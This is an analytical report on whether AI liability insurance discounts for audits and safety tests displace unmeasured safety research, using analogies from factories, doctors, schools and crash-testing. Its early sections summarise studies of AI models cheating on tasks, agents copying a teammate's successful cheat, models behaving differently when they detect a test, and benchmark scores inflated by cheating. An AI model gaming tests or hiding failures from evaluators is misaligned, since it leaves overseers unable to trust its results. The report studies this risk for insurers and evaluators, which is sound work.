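Chance could easily explain the gap between the top two models, but not a gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times, so if each scenario had one variant, a rate of 0.8 percent would mean one cheating run in 125. For Claude Opus 5.5, the margin of error extends from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. If the refund vendor's $600,000 premium assumed a rate of 4.1 percent and moved in proportion to it, the true rate could justify any premium from about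 $176,000 to $1.14 million. An underwriter could use scores like these to turn down the worst applicants, but a discount that depended on a difference of two or three points would often reward luck.

The choice of test matters as much as its precision. Gemini 4 Neon cheats ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but on Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against misuse, its failure rate is only about four times as high for chemical misuse (5.7 against 1.4 percent) and about twice as high for biological misuse (6.2 against 2.9 percent). The ranking changes for indirect prompt injection, the attack by hidden instructions that the refund vendor has most to fear, where Google's newest models are among the strongest. If the vendor's insurer gave the discount for a low cheating rate, the vendor might choose a model that was worse at resisting the attack most likely to cost it money.

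Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Cheating is less closely linked to losses than to a score. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents described in public posts. Reward hacking appears in 6.0 percent of them and destructive actions in 17.2 percent. Nearly four fifths of the incidents did minor damage or none, and 121 were severe. On these figures, a test of cheating would miss most of what users complain about. But the comparison is rough. Nobody has verified the reports, and users are more likely to notice a deleted database than a task that an agent only pretended to finish. Gray Swan's category is also broad enough to include the deleted file, which most people would call a destructive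 action.

Anthropic research published in August 2026, which Faisal summarises, showed that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A model's cheating rate might therefore indicate some dangers that the test does not cover, which would make it a better proxy for risk than the user reports suggest.

Whether a score applies outside the test depends on how the vendor uses the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 percent did so if the teammate's cheat had succeeded. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. A vendor could pass a test on a single agent and then sell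 a product in which dozens of agents share their work.

Vaid's results also suggest that auditors could miss a risk. When an AI reviewer caught the cheat and rejected it, 34 percent of agents still cheated. An auditor who tested that reviewer would find that it worked, and might not check what the other agents had learned from the rejected work. The experiments used tasks with automated checks, which encourage cheating more than a conversation with a shopper does, so the percentages may not apply to other products.

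Developers have found that their own tests miss some failures. In July 2026 OpenAI let some staff use a model it had trained for long-running tasks, and they met new kinds of failure that its evaluations before deployment had not caught. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to build new evaluations (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the tests on that model, warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. For an underwriter, a bad result is therefore stronger evidence than a good one.

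Some published scores do not measure what their names suggest. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark and had every run audited individually. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Stern instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. An earlier NIST audit had found cheating in just 0.3 percent of logs from the same benchmark. Cheating could raise or lower a premium. On a hacking test, it makes a model look more capable than it is, and so perhaps more dangerous, while on a test of whether a refund agent handles orders correctly, it makes the model look safer.

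Safety scores may mostly reflect general capability. A more capable model understands its instructions better and makes fewer mistakes, so it may do better on a safety test even if nobody has worked on its safety. A discount for high scores would then mainly reward vendors for buying the newest model. The tracker's results partly fit this explanation, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the results would look the same if developers had trained their newer models specifically not to cheat. And if all the scores reflected one underlying ability, the models' rankings on prompt injection and cheating should be more similar than they are.

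An insurer might not mind rewarding capability if more capable models caused fewer losses, and they may cause fewer small ones. Trout and colleagues find steady gains across model generations on published benchmarks for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. But they also find that reliability is improving more slowly than capability, and that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. As agents improve, customers give them more important work, so the largest possible claim can grow even as average benchmark scores improve.

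### Do visible and hidden work compete inside a laboratory?

Certificates, tests and research all need engineers, computing power and time before a launch, and a laboratory is short of all three. OpenAI's security work in 2026 shows how one kind of safety work can delay another. According to Help Net Security, the company kept many workloads paused until it had moved them into upgraded environments, and gave priority to moving its safety and alignment work. This presumably shortened the delay for safety researchers, but some of their work evidently still had to wait for the upgrade.

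In the worked model this would be a positive *g*, at least for a few weeks. Once the secure environments existed, though, researchers could use them to study models that were previously too dangerous to run. The sign of *g* might then change, as the upgrade went from being a substitute for research to a complement to it. Insurance policies usually last a year, so an insurer that looked only at the first few months would overstate the harm.

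The July failures show how visible and hidden work can help each other. By watching a model at work, OpenAI's staff learned something that no test had revealed, and they turned it into tests that others could run. The classifiers that read a model's internal activity also help both kinds of work, because they give auditors something to measure and researchers a record of when the model misbehaves. Developers get these benefits from tests that a model can fail, but are unlikely to get them from filling in audit forms, which takes researchers' time without teaching them anything about the model. An insurer that used a single *g* for both tests and forms would set the wrong discount for each.

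Requiring visible safety work can even lead a company to delay a release, which is the safety measure hardest for an insurer to see. OpenAI says that its models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release. EconoTimes reports that these demands for evidence slow OpenAI's releases, and the company has held models back when they needed more time to meet the standard. An insurer that insisted on good evidence before launch would therefore get some delay too, without having to judge whether the delay was wise. This works only if the company is willing to postpone a launch until the model passes review. If it fixes the launch date first, the review takes up researchers' time instead.

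Visible and hidden safety work may both compete more with capability research than with each other. Heath reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety, which could in principle let it expand both its testing and its safety research. An insurer's discount for testing would displace safety research if both had to share a fixed safety budget, but not if the company paid for extra testers with money meant for its next model.

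Developers have other reasons to favour visible work, even without an insurance discount. Trout argues that they do too little safety research because it has high fixed costs and much of the benefit goes to others. If Anthropic published a reliable way to detect deception in models, Google could use it too, whereas a certificate helps only the company that holds it. Because a company captures only part of the value of its safety research, that research is easier to displace, but there may also be less of it to displace.

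Public evidence on how laboratories divide their effort is too limited to show whether insurance discounts draw effort away from safety work that insurers cannot check. *Whose Safety?* documents a falling share of interpretability in published safety research, but that figure covers the whole field and leaves out unpublished company work. A company can also publish more papers while moving people off research, because papers appear months after the work. Announcements of a shift "towards safety" don't help either, since writing up an audit and studying a model's internals would both count. To measure displacement, an insurer would need a developer's staff hours and computing use by project, before and after the discount. Developers could supply those figures more easily than they could prove the quality of their research, and an underwriter could ask for them at renewal.

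## What happened in schools, hospitals and factories that rewarded measured tasks?

Nobody has recorded how a premium discount changes the work of an AI developer's researchers, but economists and health researchers have recorded comparable changes among factory workers, doctors, teachers and nursing homes. None of these cases involves insurance cover, so moral hazard from being insured cannot explain any shift in effort from unmeasured to measured tasks.

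### Factory workers and secret inspectors

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports the cleanest of these tests, run in five factories in Fujian, China. The 126 workers packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5 percent of the products and kept no record of who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every item and trace each defect to a worker. For about a day, a randomly chosen half of the workers could earn a bonus of about 40 percent of base pay for output above an hourly target, while the other half got only a letter encouraging them to work hard. Then the two groups swapped.

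Compared with the letter alone, the bonus raised output by 16.2 percent and the defect rate by 72.4 percent. The defect figure is a regression estimate on a logarithmic scale, and defects were very rare to begin with. In the raw averages, workers made 1.6 percent of all possible mistakes with the bonus and 1.2 percent without it. The bonus still raised output after defects were subtracted.

Whether such a bonus is worth paying depends on how much a defect costs. Suppose a worker makes 100 clocks an hour and each clock can have at most one defect. Going by the raw averages, the bonus adds about 16 clocks and two thirds of a defect an hour, so it does harm only if a defect costs more than about 25 times what a clock earns. Few clock defects cost that much, but a flaw in a widely used AI model could.

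The trade-off appeared only among workers on a fixed hourly wage, whose output rose by 29.0 percent and whose defect rate rose by 97.0 percent. Workers already on piece rates raised their output by 3.7 percent, with no statistically significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues suggest that these workers may already have been close to their maximum output. Similarly, a discount for more tests might change little for a developer whose customers already insist on test results.

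### British family doctors

In 2004 the United Kingdom introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, under which up to a quarter of family doctors' income depended on quality targets. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (2011), followed 148 English practices with 653,500 patients. They compared 23 activities the scheme rewarded with 19 it did not, and measured each against a projection of its trend over the three years to 2003.

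In the scheme's first year, rewarded measurement tasks, such as recording blood pressure, were 14.5 percentage points above the projection, while unrewarded ones stayed on trend. By the third year, the rewarded tasks were 3.9 points above the projection and the unrewarded ones were 5.6 points below it. Prescribing followed a similar but weaker pattern, ending 2.9 points above the projection for rewarded tasks and 1.7 points below it for unrewarded ones.

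Care could improve and still fall below the projection. The scheme did not reward blood glucose tests for patients with high blood pressure, yet the share of these patients with a test on record rose from 25 percent in 2000–01 to 46 percent two years later and 78 percent in 2006–07. The projection for 2006–07 was 91 percent, but doctors might not have reached that level even if they had not been paid for other tasks.

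The scheme began everywhere at once, so Doran and colleagues had no practices outside it to compare with. They tested their method by predicting 2002–03 from the two years before it, and it worked well, but predicting one year ahead is much easier than predicting four. If the projections for measurement tasks were 5 points too high by the third year, the true effects would be a gain of 8.9 points on rewarded tasks and a loss of only 0.6 on unrewarded ones. The gap between the two would still be 9.5 points, but a gap that size can also appear when a reward improves performance on one task and has no effect on the other.

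Some of the individual results look more like displacement. Patients with chronic lung disease and patients with congestive heart disease get the same flu injection, often from the same staff in the same season, but the scheme rewarded vaccinating only the lung patients. Their vaccination rate ended 10.4 points above its projection, while the heart patients' rate ended 5.2 points below its own.

*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. The median rewarded activity was 6.1 points above its earlier trend after one year and 0.7 points above it after three. The median unrewarded activity was on trend after one year and 1.9 points below it after three, but all 19 unrewarded activities come from Doran and colleagues, so this is not new evidence. In other studies in the review, patients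 reported slightly worse continuity of care, and many practice staff felt that they paid less attention to unrewarded care. However, some studies found that rewarding an activity for one group of patients also improved it for groups that the scheme left out.

### Chicago schools

In 1996–97, Chicago's public schools attached heavy consequences to reading and maths scores on a single test, but none to science or social studies. Schools where fewer than 15 percent of pupils reached national norms in reading went on probation, and their teachers could lose their jobs. Pupils in three grades had to pass reading and maths to move up.

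Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared pupils in two grades before and after the change. Scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread) in maths, 0.17 in reading, 0.08 in science and 0.05 in social studies. Jacob interprets the smaller gains in science and social studies as a sign that schools moved resources out of subjects that didn't count. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only two cohorts in each grade, so it can't show whether science scores would have risen faster under the old rules. Better reading may also have helped pupils with the science test.

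The weakest pupils' results are better evidence of a shift. These pupils faced the most pressure in maths and reading, and in those subjects they roughly kept pace with stronger pupils in similar schools. But they gained 0.08 standard deviations less in science and 0.07 less in social studies.

Teaching also narrowed within the rewarded subjects. Chicago's pupils took a separate state exam in maths and reading that carried no consequences under the new policy, and their scores on it did not jump when the policy began. On the test that counted, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points for basic maths skills but by only 1.7 for harder ones such as estimation and word problems. An insurer that tracked a developer's score on one benchmark could mistake a similarly narrow gain for a general one. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, where their scores often didn't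 count, which was gaming in cases where the pupils did not need it.

### Nursing homes and Californian medical groups

American nursing homes had to publish some measures of their quality but not others, and their reward for good scores came from customers. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that scores improved on the published measures and worsened on the unpublished ones, but found no evidence that the homes cut the inputs that quality depends on. This pattern is close to a textbook case of effort substitution. The pressure on the homes resembles the pressure on an agent vendor whose customers ask for a certificate.

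In California the results were much less clear. In *Can you get what you pay for?*, Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010) studied medical groups that treated patients for the health insurer PacifiCare. In March 2002 PacifiCare announced bonuses for groups that met targets for screening, testing and vaccination. It would pay the bonuses from July 2003, starting with care given in 2002, and an average group could earn about $30,000 a year. Five more insurers joined for care given from 2003, which made the possible bonuses about ten times as large. Mullen and colleagues compared the California groups with PacifiCare's groups in Oregon and Washington, which got no bonuses.

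Cervical cancer screening rates did not respond to the small bonuses, but under the larger ones they rose by 3.5 percentage points in the first year and 6.0 in the second. Breast cancer screening rates hardly changed. Most of the unrewarded measures did not change significantly either, and Mullen and colleagues conclude that the programmes neither greatly improved quality nor caused notable disruption.

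One unrewarded measure, chlamydia screening, fell by 2.5 points under the small bonuses and 5.3 under the larger ones. When the insurers began rewarding it in 2004, the estimated shortfall shrank to 1.6 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance. This pattern is what we would expect if the bonuses drew effort away from unrewarded care, but with more than a dozen measures under study, it could also appear by chance.

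It is not unusual for studies to find that rewarding measured tasks did not draw effort away from other work. Kelman and Friedman found no such shift in English emergency departments. Hong and colleagues list several earlier experiments in which rewarding quantity did not reduce quality, and others in Kenya and India in which paying teachers for results did not harm performance on unrewarded measures.

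### How much unrewarded work changed

Each number in the table is the change in unrewarded work divided by the change in rewarded work. A negative number means that unrewarded work fell, or fell behind its trend, as rewarded work rose.

| Setting | Change in rewarded work | Change in unrewarded work | Unrewarded change per unit of rewarded change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese factories | Output up 16.2% | Possible mistakes avoided down 0.4% | −0.025 |
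| British doctors, measurement, year 1 | 14.5 points above trend | 0.3 points above trend (not significant) | 0.02 |
| British doctors, measurement, year 3 | 3.9 points above trend | 5.6 points below trend | −1.4 |
| British doctors, prescribing, year 1 | 4.3 points above trend | 0.9 points below trend (not significant) | −0.2 |
| British doctors, prescribing, year 3 | 2.9 points above trend | 1.7 points below trend | −0.6 |
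| Chicago schools | Average of maths and reading up 0.20 standard deviations | Average of science and social studies up 0.06 | 0.3 |
| US nursing homes | Published measures improved | Unpublished measures worsened | Negative, size unknown |
| Californian medical groups, 2003 | Average of five measures up 0.7 points | Average of four measures down 1.6 points | Not meaningful, because rewarded work barely changed |

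These ratios should not be averaged, because they rest on different comparisons. The factory figure compares workers with and without a bonus, the British figures compare doctors' results with a projection, and the Chicago figures compare pupils with an earlier cohort. The ratios also depend heavily on the unit used. Quality in the factories hardly changed when measured by mistakes avoided, but it fell by 4.5 percent for each 1 percent of extra output when measured by defects. The ratios describe results, whereas *g* in the worked model describes work. A ratio of −1.4 would match a *g* of 1.4 only if a unit of each kind of work changed its own measure by the same amount, and the model does not allow a *g* above 1.

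### What separates large displacement from small

A weak reward displaces little other work because it has little effect on behaviour. Rosenthal and Frank (2006) reviewed the early evidence on paying for quality in health care and found few effects. They thought this might be because the bonuses were small and each payer often covered only a fraction of a provider's patients. But a strong reward does not always displace much either. The British scheme tied up to a quarter of doctors' income to its targets from the start, yet unrewarded care continued on its earlier trend in the first year.

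Rewards from different sources also compete. In 2003 PacifiCare began to reward prescribing preferred antibiotics as well, while the wider group of insurers rewarded other things. By 2004 the share of preferred antibiotics had fallen 3.4 percentage points relative to the groups in Oregon and Washington. Mullen and colleagues explain that even a rewarded task can decline if other tasks pay better. Red teaming could likewise decline despite a modest insurance discount if regulators and large customers were asking for something else.

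It also matters whether the two kinds of work need the same people's time. Among the ten unrewarded prescribing activities in the British study, four required a practice to find patients and treat them, such as giving bone-strengthening drugs to people with osteoporosis. Three of those four ended 5 to 13 points below their projected levels. The other six required doctors to avoid an unsuitable drug, and none fell by more than half a point. This contrast fits a shortage of time, since avoiding a drug needs no extra appointment. It does not prove it, because in four of the six, doctors were already avoiding the unsuitable drug for almost all patients, which left little room for change.

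Performance on closely related tasks does not always improve together. Mullen and colleagues expected a computerised reminder system to help both rewarded and unrewarded screening. Cervical and chlamydia screening both depend on identifying the right women and booking them in, and medical groups that did well on one tended to do well on the other. Even so, the rate of one rose while the other fell. A developer's testing tools could likewise make interpretability research easier without anyone using them for it.

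Professional motives protected unmeasured work less than one might expect. Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* found that nonprofit nursing homes responded to the published measures as strongly as for-profit ones, with the same decline in quality outside those measures. Nonprofit status is a crude sign of what motivates staff, but on this evidence an AI developer's public mission would be a poor reason to assume that rewards will not displace unmeasured work. Payment may also weaken existing motives. When the British scheme stopped paying for an activity, recorded quality fell by a median of 12.8 points after three years. Ho and colleagues suggest that payment may have reduced doctors' internal motivation to maintain quality, though some of the drop probably reflects doctors who still did the work but stopped recording it.

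Whether anyone with influence can see the unrewarded work best explains the differences between the factory experiments. In an earlier experiment at one of the same Chinese factories, workers were paid for quantity on tasks where managers could observe quality, and quality held up. Hong and colleagues also describe an experiment in which an economics journal paid its referees to report on time. The referees were faster, and their advice to the editor, who knew who they were, was as good as before. Their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know, became slightly shorter. If this carries over to AI developers, an insurance discount for measured safety tasks should draw less effort away from a research team that outside assessors can observe than from one that nobody visits, even if the insurer can't make research quality a term of the policy.

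### From clinics and workers to a few large firms

A British practice has a fixed number of doctors, and a Chicago school has a fixed number of hours in the day. A frontier developer can hire, or take engineers off its next product, so measured work might displace less unmeasured work there. The nursing homes are the closest match because they also decide how to divide a budget. They could presumably have hired too, but their unpublished measures still got worse.

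An insurer could miss the effect by checking too early. British doctors' unrewarded care kept to its earlier trend in the first year and fell below it only later, so an insurer that checked for displacement at the end of a one-year policy might find none and conclude that its discount was harmless. The factory experiment could show only quick responses, because each session lasted about three days, which is long enough for a worker to hurry but not for a company to reorganise a department.

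Hong and colleagues could average over 126 people, some of whom hardly responded to the bonus. With only three or four frontier developers, there is no reliable average, and the outcome depends on how a few executives treat the discount. One company might ignore it, while another might make the certificate a goal for its whole safety team.

All of these researchers also had to measure the unrewarded work. They could count defects, blood tests and science scores, but there is no record of a doctor's interest in a symptom the patient mentions while leaving. Interpretability research is more like that interest than like a blood test. If people first give up the work that nobody can count, these studies understate displacement, especially for the safety work that insurers find hardest to check.

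## What happened when insurers and certifiers rewarded visible safety measures?

American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect occupants. Carmakers benefit from a good rating through sales rather than a premium discount. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, carmakers design vehicles with the tests in mind because they know buyers consult the ratings.

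Two proposals for AI insurance use the institute as a model. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) argues that the institute's ratings stay honest because the insurers behind it have money at stake. Trout and colleagues want insurers to set up a similar body to study the risks of AI agents. The institute also measures how a car performs in a crash instead of checking which parts it has, so its ratings should be the least likely of any reward for visible safety work to distort effort.

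### The side of the car that nobody tested

In 2012 IIHS added a new frontal test, because drivers were still dying in cars that did well in its older one. In the small overlap test, a car going 40 miles an hour hits a rigid barrier with the driver's-side quarter of its front, much as if that corner had struck a tree or a pole. The impact misses most of the structure that absorbs energy in other frontal crashes, and at first most models did badly. Thirteen carmakers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those earned a good rating, the highest of four grades.

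IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes how the institute took seven small SUVs with good ratings on the driver's side and ran the same crash test on the passenger's side.

| Small SUV | Passenger-side result | Did the two sides look alike? | How much further the structure caved in on the passenger's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Yes | Slightly |
| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Yes | Hardly at all |
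| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Yes | Slightly |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Yes | Substantially |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | No | 10 inches |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Yes | Substantially |
| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | No | 13 inches |

The Rogue's door-hinge pillar tore off and the RAV4's door came open, which could have let a passenger fall out. Engineers who removed the bumper covers could see that these two cars had different structures on each side. They saw no such difference in the Forester or the CX-5, whose makers had probably used a stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side only. An inspector who looked for reinforcement without crashing the car would have missed the extra strength on that side.

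Six of the seven cars fell short of a good rating, but only four of them fit the idea that carmakers strengthened just the side that counted toward ratings. The Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides. It lost marks because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. The small differences between the two sides in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between tests. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals also help brace the driver's footwell, so cars are naturally uneven. Still, *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016), the study behind these results, attributes the different ratings mainly to greater intrusion on the passenger's side.

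Two extra crash tests help to separate the effect of carmakers' incentives from that of cars' natural asymmetry. IIHS ran its older frontal test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did about as well as they had on the driver's side. Countries where people drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, so a company selling worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and no one had been running it on both sides. The RAV4 protected both front seats in the older test but only the driver's seat in the small overlap test. Two cars are a small sample, but a steering column can't explain a 13-inch gap that appears in only one of the two frontal tests.

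Improving only the driver's side may have been sensible for a while, because every car has a driver and many have no passenger. IIHS had also encouraged carmakers to start with that side if it let them improve more models sooner. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and four years after the test began, some companies still had not improved the passenger side.

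### The version of the truck that was due for testing

IIHS (2015) found a similar gap between two versions of Ford's F-150 pickup. The institute usually tests only the most popular body style, in this case the crew cab, which has four full doors. Ford had added parts to the crew cab's front frame that it left out of the extended cab, which has smaller rear doors. The crew cab earned a good rating. When IIHS also tested the extended cab, the driver's compartment collapsed, the steering column moved back nearly eight inches, and the truck got a marginal rating. Federal crash tests had given both versions five stars for front and side protection.

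David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, said Ford had added the parts to earn the rating and an award. Ford told Autoblog (2015) that it had started with the crew cab because that version made up 83 percent of the truck's retail sales that year, and that the other versions would get similar changes in the 2016 model. Both accounts could be true, since IIHS tests the best-selling version. An AI developer whose insurer audits only its most popular product could also say it improved that product first because of its popularity, and the insurer would have trouble telling whether the audit was the real reason.

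IIHS then began testing two body styles of each large pickup. The 2016 extended cab earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Tough test for pickups* (2016). In the same round of tests, Chevrolet's and Toyota's extended cabs did better than their larger crew cabs, so a gap in results between two versions of a truck does not by itself show that the maker built one of them for the test.

### What changed when the passenger's side counted

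When IIHS published the SUV results in June 2016, it warned that it might start rating the passenger's side. It did so in October 2017, and required an acceptable or good rating for its top award for 2018. Of the first 13 cars, ten were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). None was rated poor or marginal for structure. The main remaining problem was airbags that left passengers' heads at risk.

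These were midsize cars, so comparing ten out of 13 with one SUV out of seven exaggerates what carmakers had achieved in 16 months. FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018) reports that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in April 2018, which is a fairer comparison. However, the two groups of seven may contain different models, and chance could produce a difference this large about one time in ten.

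Carmakers improved passenger-side protection unevenly. Automotive World's *Most pickups need better passenger side protection* reports that of the 11 crew-cab pickups IIHS had rated on the passenger's side by 2019, five were marginal and one was poor. The Subaru Forester kept its marginal rating through the 2018 model year, while the Subaru Outback earned a good one in 2017. Most vehicles now earn good ratings on the passenger's side. Since 2024, IIHS has combined the two sides into a single rating, so a carmaker cannot earn a good rating by strengthening only one side.

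The institute found the same problem in the back seat, but took much longer to notice it. Its original frontal test, which began in 1995, had a dummy only in the driver's seat. By 2022 every new vehicle earned a good rating in that test. IIHS then put a second dummy behind the driver, and only two of 15 small SUVs earned a good rating while nine were rated poor, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022). Carmakers had equipped front seats more often than back seats with belts that tighten at the start of a crash and then give way slightly to protect the chest. In vehicles from 2007 onward, a belted person in the back was 46 percent more likely to suffer a fatal injury than one in the front. After the institute began rating the back seat, results improved there too, and about 60 percent of the 2025 models it tested reached an acceptable level,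 according to ConsumerAffairs' *IIHS Safety Tests and Awards*.

### Neglect is not displacement

None of this shows that the tests made any seat more dangerous. IIHS says explicitly that the back seat did not become less safe. It fell behind because the front improved. The passenger's side has no small overlap results from before 2012, but nothing suggests that carmakers weakened it to free up resources for the driver's side.

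In the worked model, this looks like a *g* close to zero, where the reward increases the rewarded work and leaves other work unchanged. Carmakers also resemble the teacher who never led discussions. They were doing little about small overlap crashes on either side of the car before 2012, so there was little effort for the test to draw away. AI developers differ in both respects. Some already do research that no insurer asks for, and the people who do it could be preparing for an audit instead.

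The tests also seem to have saved lives. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared driver deaths with the number of drivers in police-recorded crashes, adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Compared with drivers of cars rated poor, drivers of cars rated good were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash, and drivers of cars rated acceptable were 11 percent less likely. Almost all the benefit therefore came from moving from poor to acceptable, so an insurer that gave a larger discount for a good rating than for an acceptable one would have paid for very little extra safety. An AI insurer that lowered premiums for each step up in test scores could make the same mistake without knowing it, because it would have no record of deaths or losses to check the steps against.

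The institute's own estimate is larger. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) calculates how many more people would have died if the share of cars with good ratings had stayed where it was when each test began. It estimates that the program saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024, for $600 million in funding from insurers. The driver-side small overlap test accounts for about 3,592 of those lives and the passenger-side test for 185.

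These figures may give the institute too much credit because they do not adjust for the driver's age or the car's weight, and because carmakers were also responding to federal tests and standards. But Schumacher and colleagues limit much of the comparison to cars with similar safety equipment. When the federal road safety agency counted lives saved, it mostly declined to credit any testing programme, because it had already counted improvements made at the same time.

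The figure of 185 lives also does not show that neglecting the passenger's side hardly mattered. The passenger-side test started five years later, and the calculation covers deaths in both front seats. It therefore includes drivers whom the change could not have helped, which dilutes any benefit to passengers.

Weil argues that the precautions that reduce insurable losses from AI, such as tighter security and closer monitoring of agents, largely also reduce the risk of catastrophes too big to insure. The crash tests support a weaker version of this claim. Three of the seven SUVs had similar structures on both sides, so some of the benefit reached the untested passenger seat. The makers of the other four knew how to protect the passenger, having already done the equivalent work on the driver's side, but did not do it. Better containment of AI agents may well help against catastrophes, but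 an insurer that relied on this would need to check that it does, as IIHS eventually checked passenger protection.

IIHS could check easily because it only had to move the barrier and add a dummy. An insurer that suspects a developer of neglecting interpretability research has no comparable test.

### Safety certificates and injuries at work

Most certificates that AI companies can get today confirm that a company has certain procedures, rather than measuring performance as a crash test does. The closest evidence on such certificates comes from OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that companies around the world adopted voluntarily. It required certain processes but did not set a maximum number of injuries. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) tested whether certified workplaces were safer by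 matching records from some of the largest certification companies with government data on injuries at American workplaces.

Certified workplaces had fewer injuries, both because safer workplaces were more likely to seek a certificate and because workplaces improved after certification. Each additional case of injury or illness was associated with a 21 percent fall in the probability that a workplace would adopt the standard in the next two years, according to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*. For each additional case serious enough to keep someone off work, the odds fell by 36 percent. After certification, companies had 20 percent fewer cases than similar companies without a certificate. The exact figures deserve some caution because Bureau Veritas sells certification and its summary may describe an earlier version of the study.

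Matching removes only the differences that researchers can see. If a factory's new safety manager replaces the old machine guards and also applies for a certificate, the estimated effect of certification will include the injuries prevented by the guards. Employers also report their own injuries, and one that wants to keep its certificate has a reason not to report a sprained wrist. The 20 percent is therefore probably an upper estimate of what certification itself achieved.

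A certificate that changes nothing can still help an insurer identify safer customers and fairly charge them less, but this stops working when the discount is large enough to attract everyone else. Suppose ordinary factories have ten injuries a year, and the safer ones that seek a certificate have eight, which certification cuts to 6.4. An insurer comparing the two groups would see 36 percent fewer injuries at certified factories and might cut their premiums by 36 percent. When the ordinary factories then get certified to claim the discount, their injuries fall by only 20 percent, from ten to eight. The insurer loses money on each of them and can no longer use the certificate to tell which factories were safer to begin with.

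The same thing could happen to an AI certificate. The first vendors to get one may be those that already take safety seriously, so their good record would partly reflect habits they had before certification. An insurer that based its discount on that record would give later applicants too large a discount. Those applicants would have the strongest reason to move staff onto the audit and would be doing the least safety work outside it.

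The injury figures offer some reassurance about displacement because injuries depend on all of a factory's safety work, including work that auditors don't check. Certified factories had fewer injuries than their matches, so if preparing for audits drew supervisors away from the shop floor, the new procedures still prevented more accidents than their absence caused. But this result is an average across factories. Elsewhere, a small group of certified workplaces carried out many of the formal processes but few specific measures to prevent harm, which may mean the processes were for show. Injury counts, like an insurer's everyday claims, are also a poor measure of the care that prevents rare disasters, such as maintaining the valve that stops an explosion.

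### Cyber insurance

Underwriters assessing a company's computer security, like those assessing an AI agent, rely heavily on what the company tells them about systems they cannot fully inspect. Cyber insurers ask applicants whether they have particular controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. If the question is loosely worded, a company that requires this only for email can answer yes, as can one that requires it for every account, and both may think they have answered honestly.

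If companies with a certain control make fewer claims, selection again explains some of the difference. A company that has set up the second login step for every employee, despite their complaints, probably also installs software updates promptly and keeps backups. A company that installs the control just to satisfy an insurer may therefore benefit less.

Insurers have tried to rely less on questionnaires by scanning applicants' systems from outside and buying data about them. In *The Technologization of Insurance*, Talesh and Cunningham (2021) studied the results using interviews across the industry and data from one supplier. They found that the technology changed how insurers priced policies and offered advice, but that its effect on customers' security was largely symbolic. This failure differs from displacement, because a company that changes little in response to an insurer's scans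 has not moved people away from other security work. However, interviews are a weak way to measure security, and insurers' demands have grown since the study, after heavy losses from ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's data and ask for payment.

The clearest sign that insurance and liability can damage unrewarded work is how companies investigate breaches. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes how companies put lawyers in charge of these investigations so that legal privilege will keep the findings out of court. To protect that privilege, the lawyers may tell investigators not to write a report or recommend improvements, and may limit who inside the company learns what went wrong. The people who could fix the weakness then know less about it, and an insurer that wants to learn which controls failed may get nothing in writing. Trout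 also lists hiding information among the things critics accuse insurers of encouraging.

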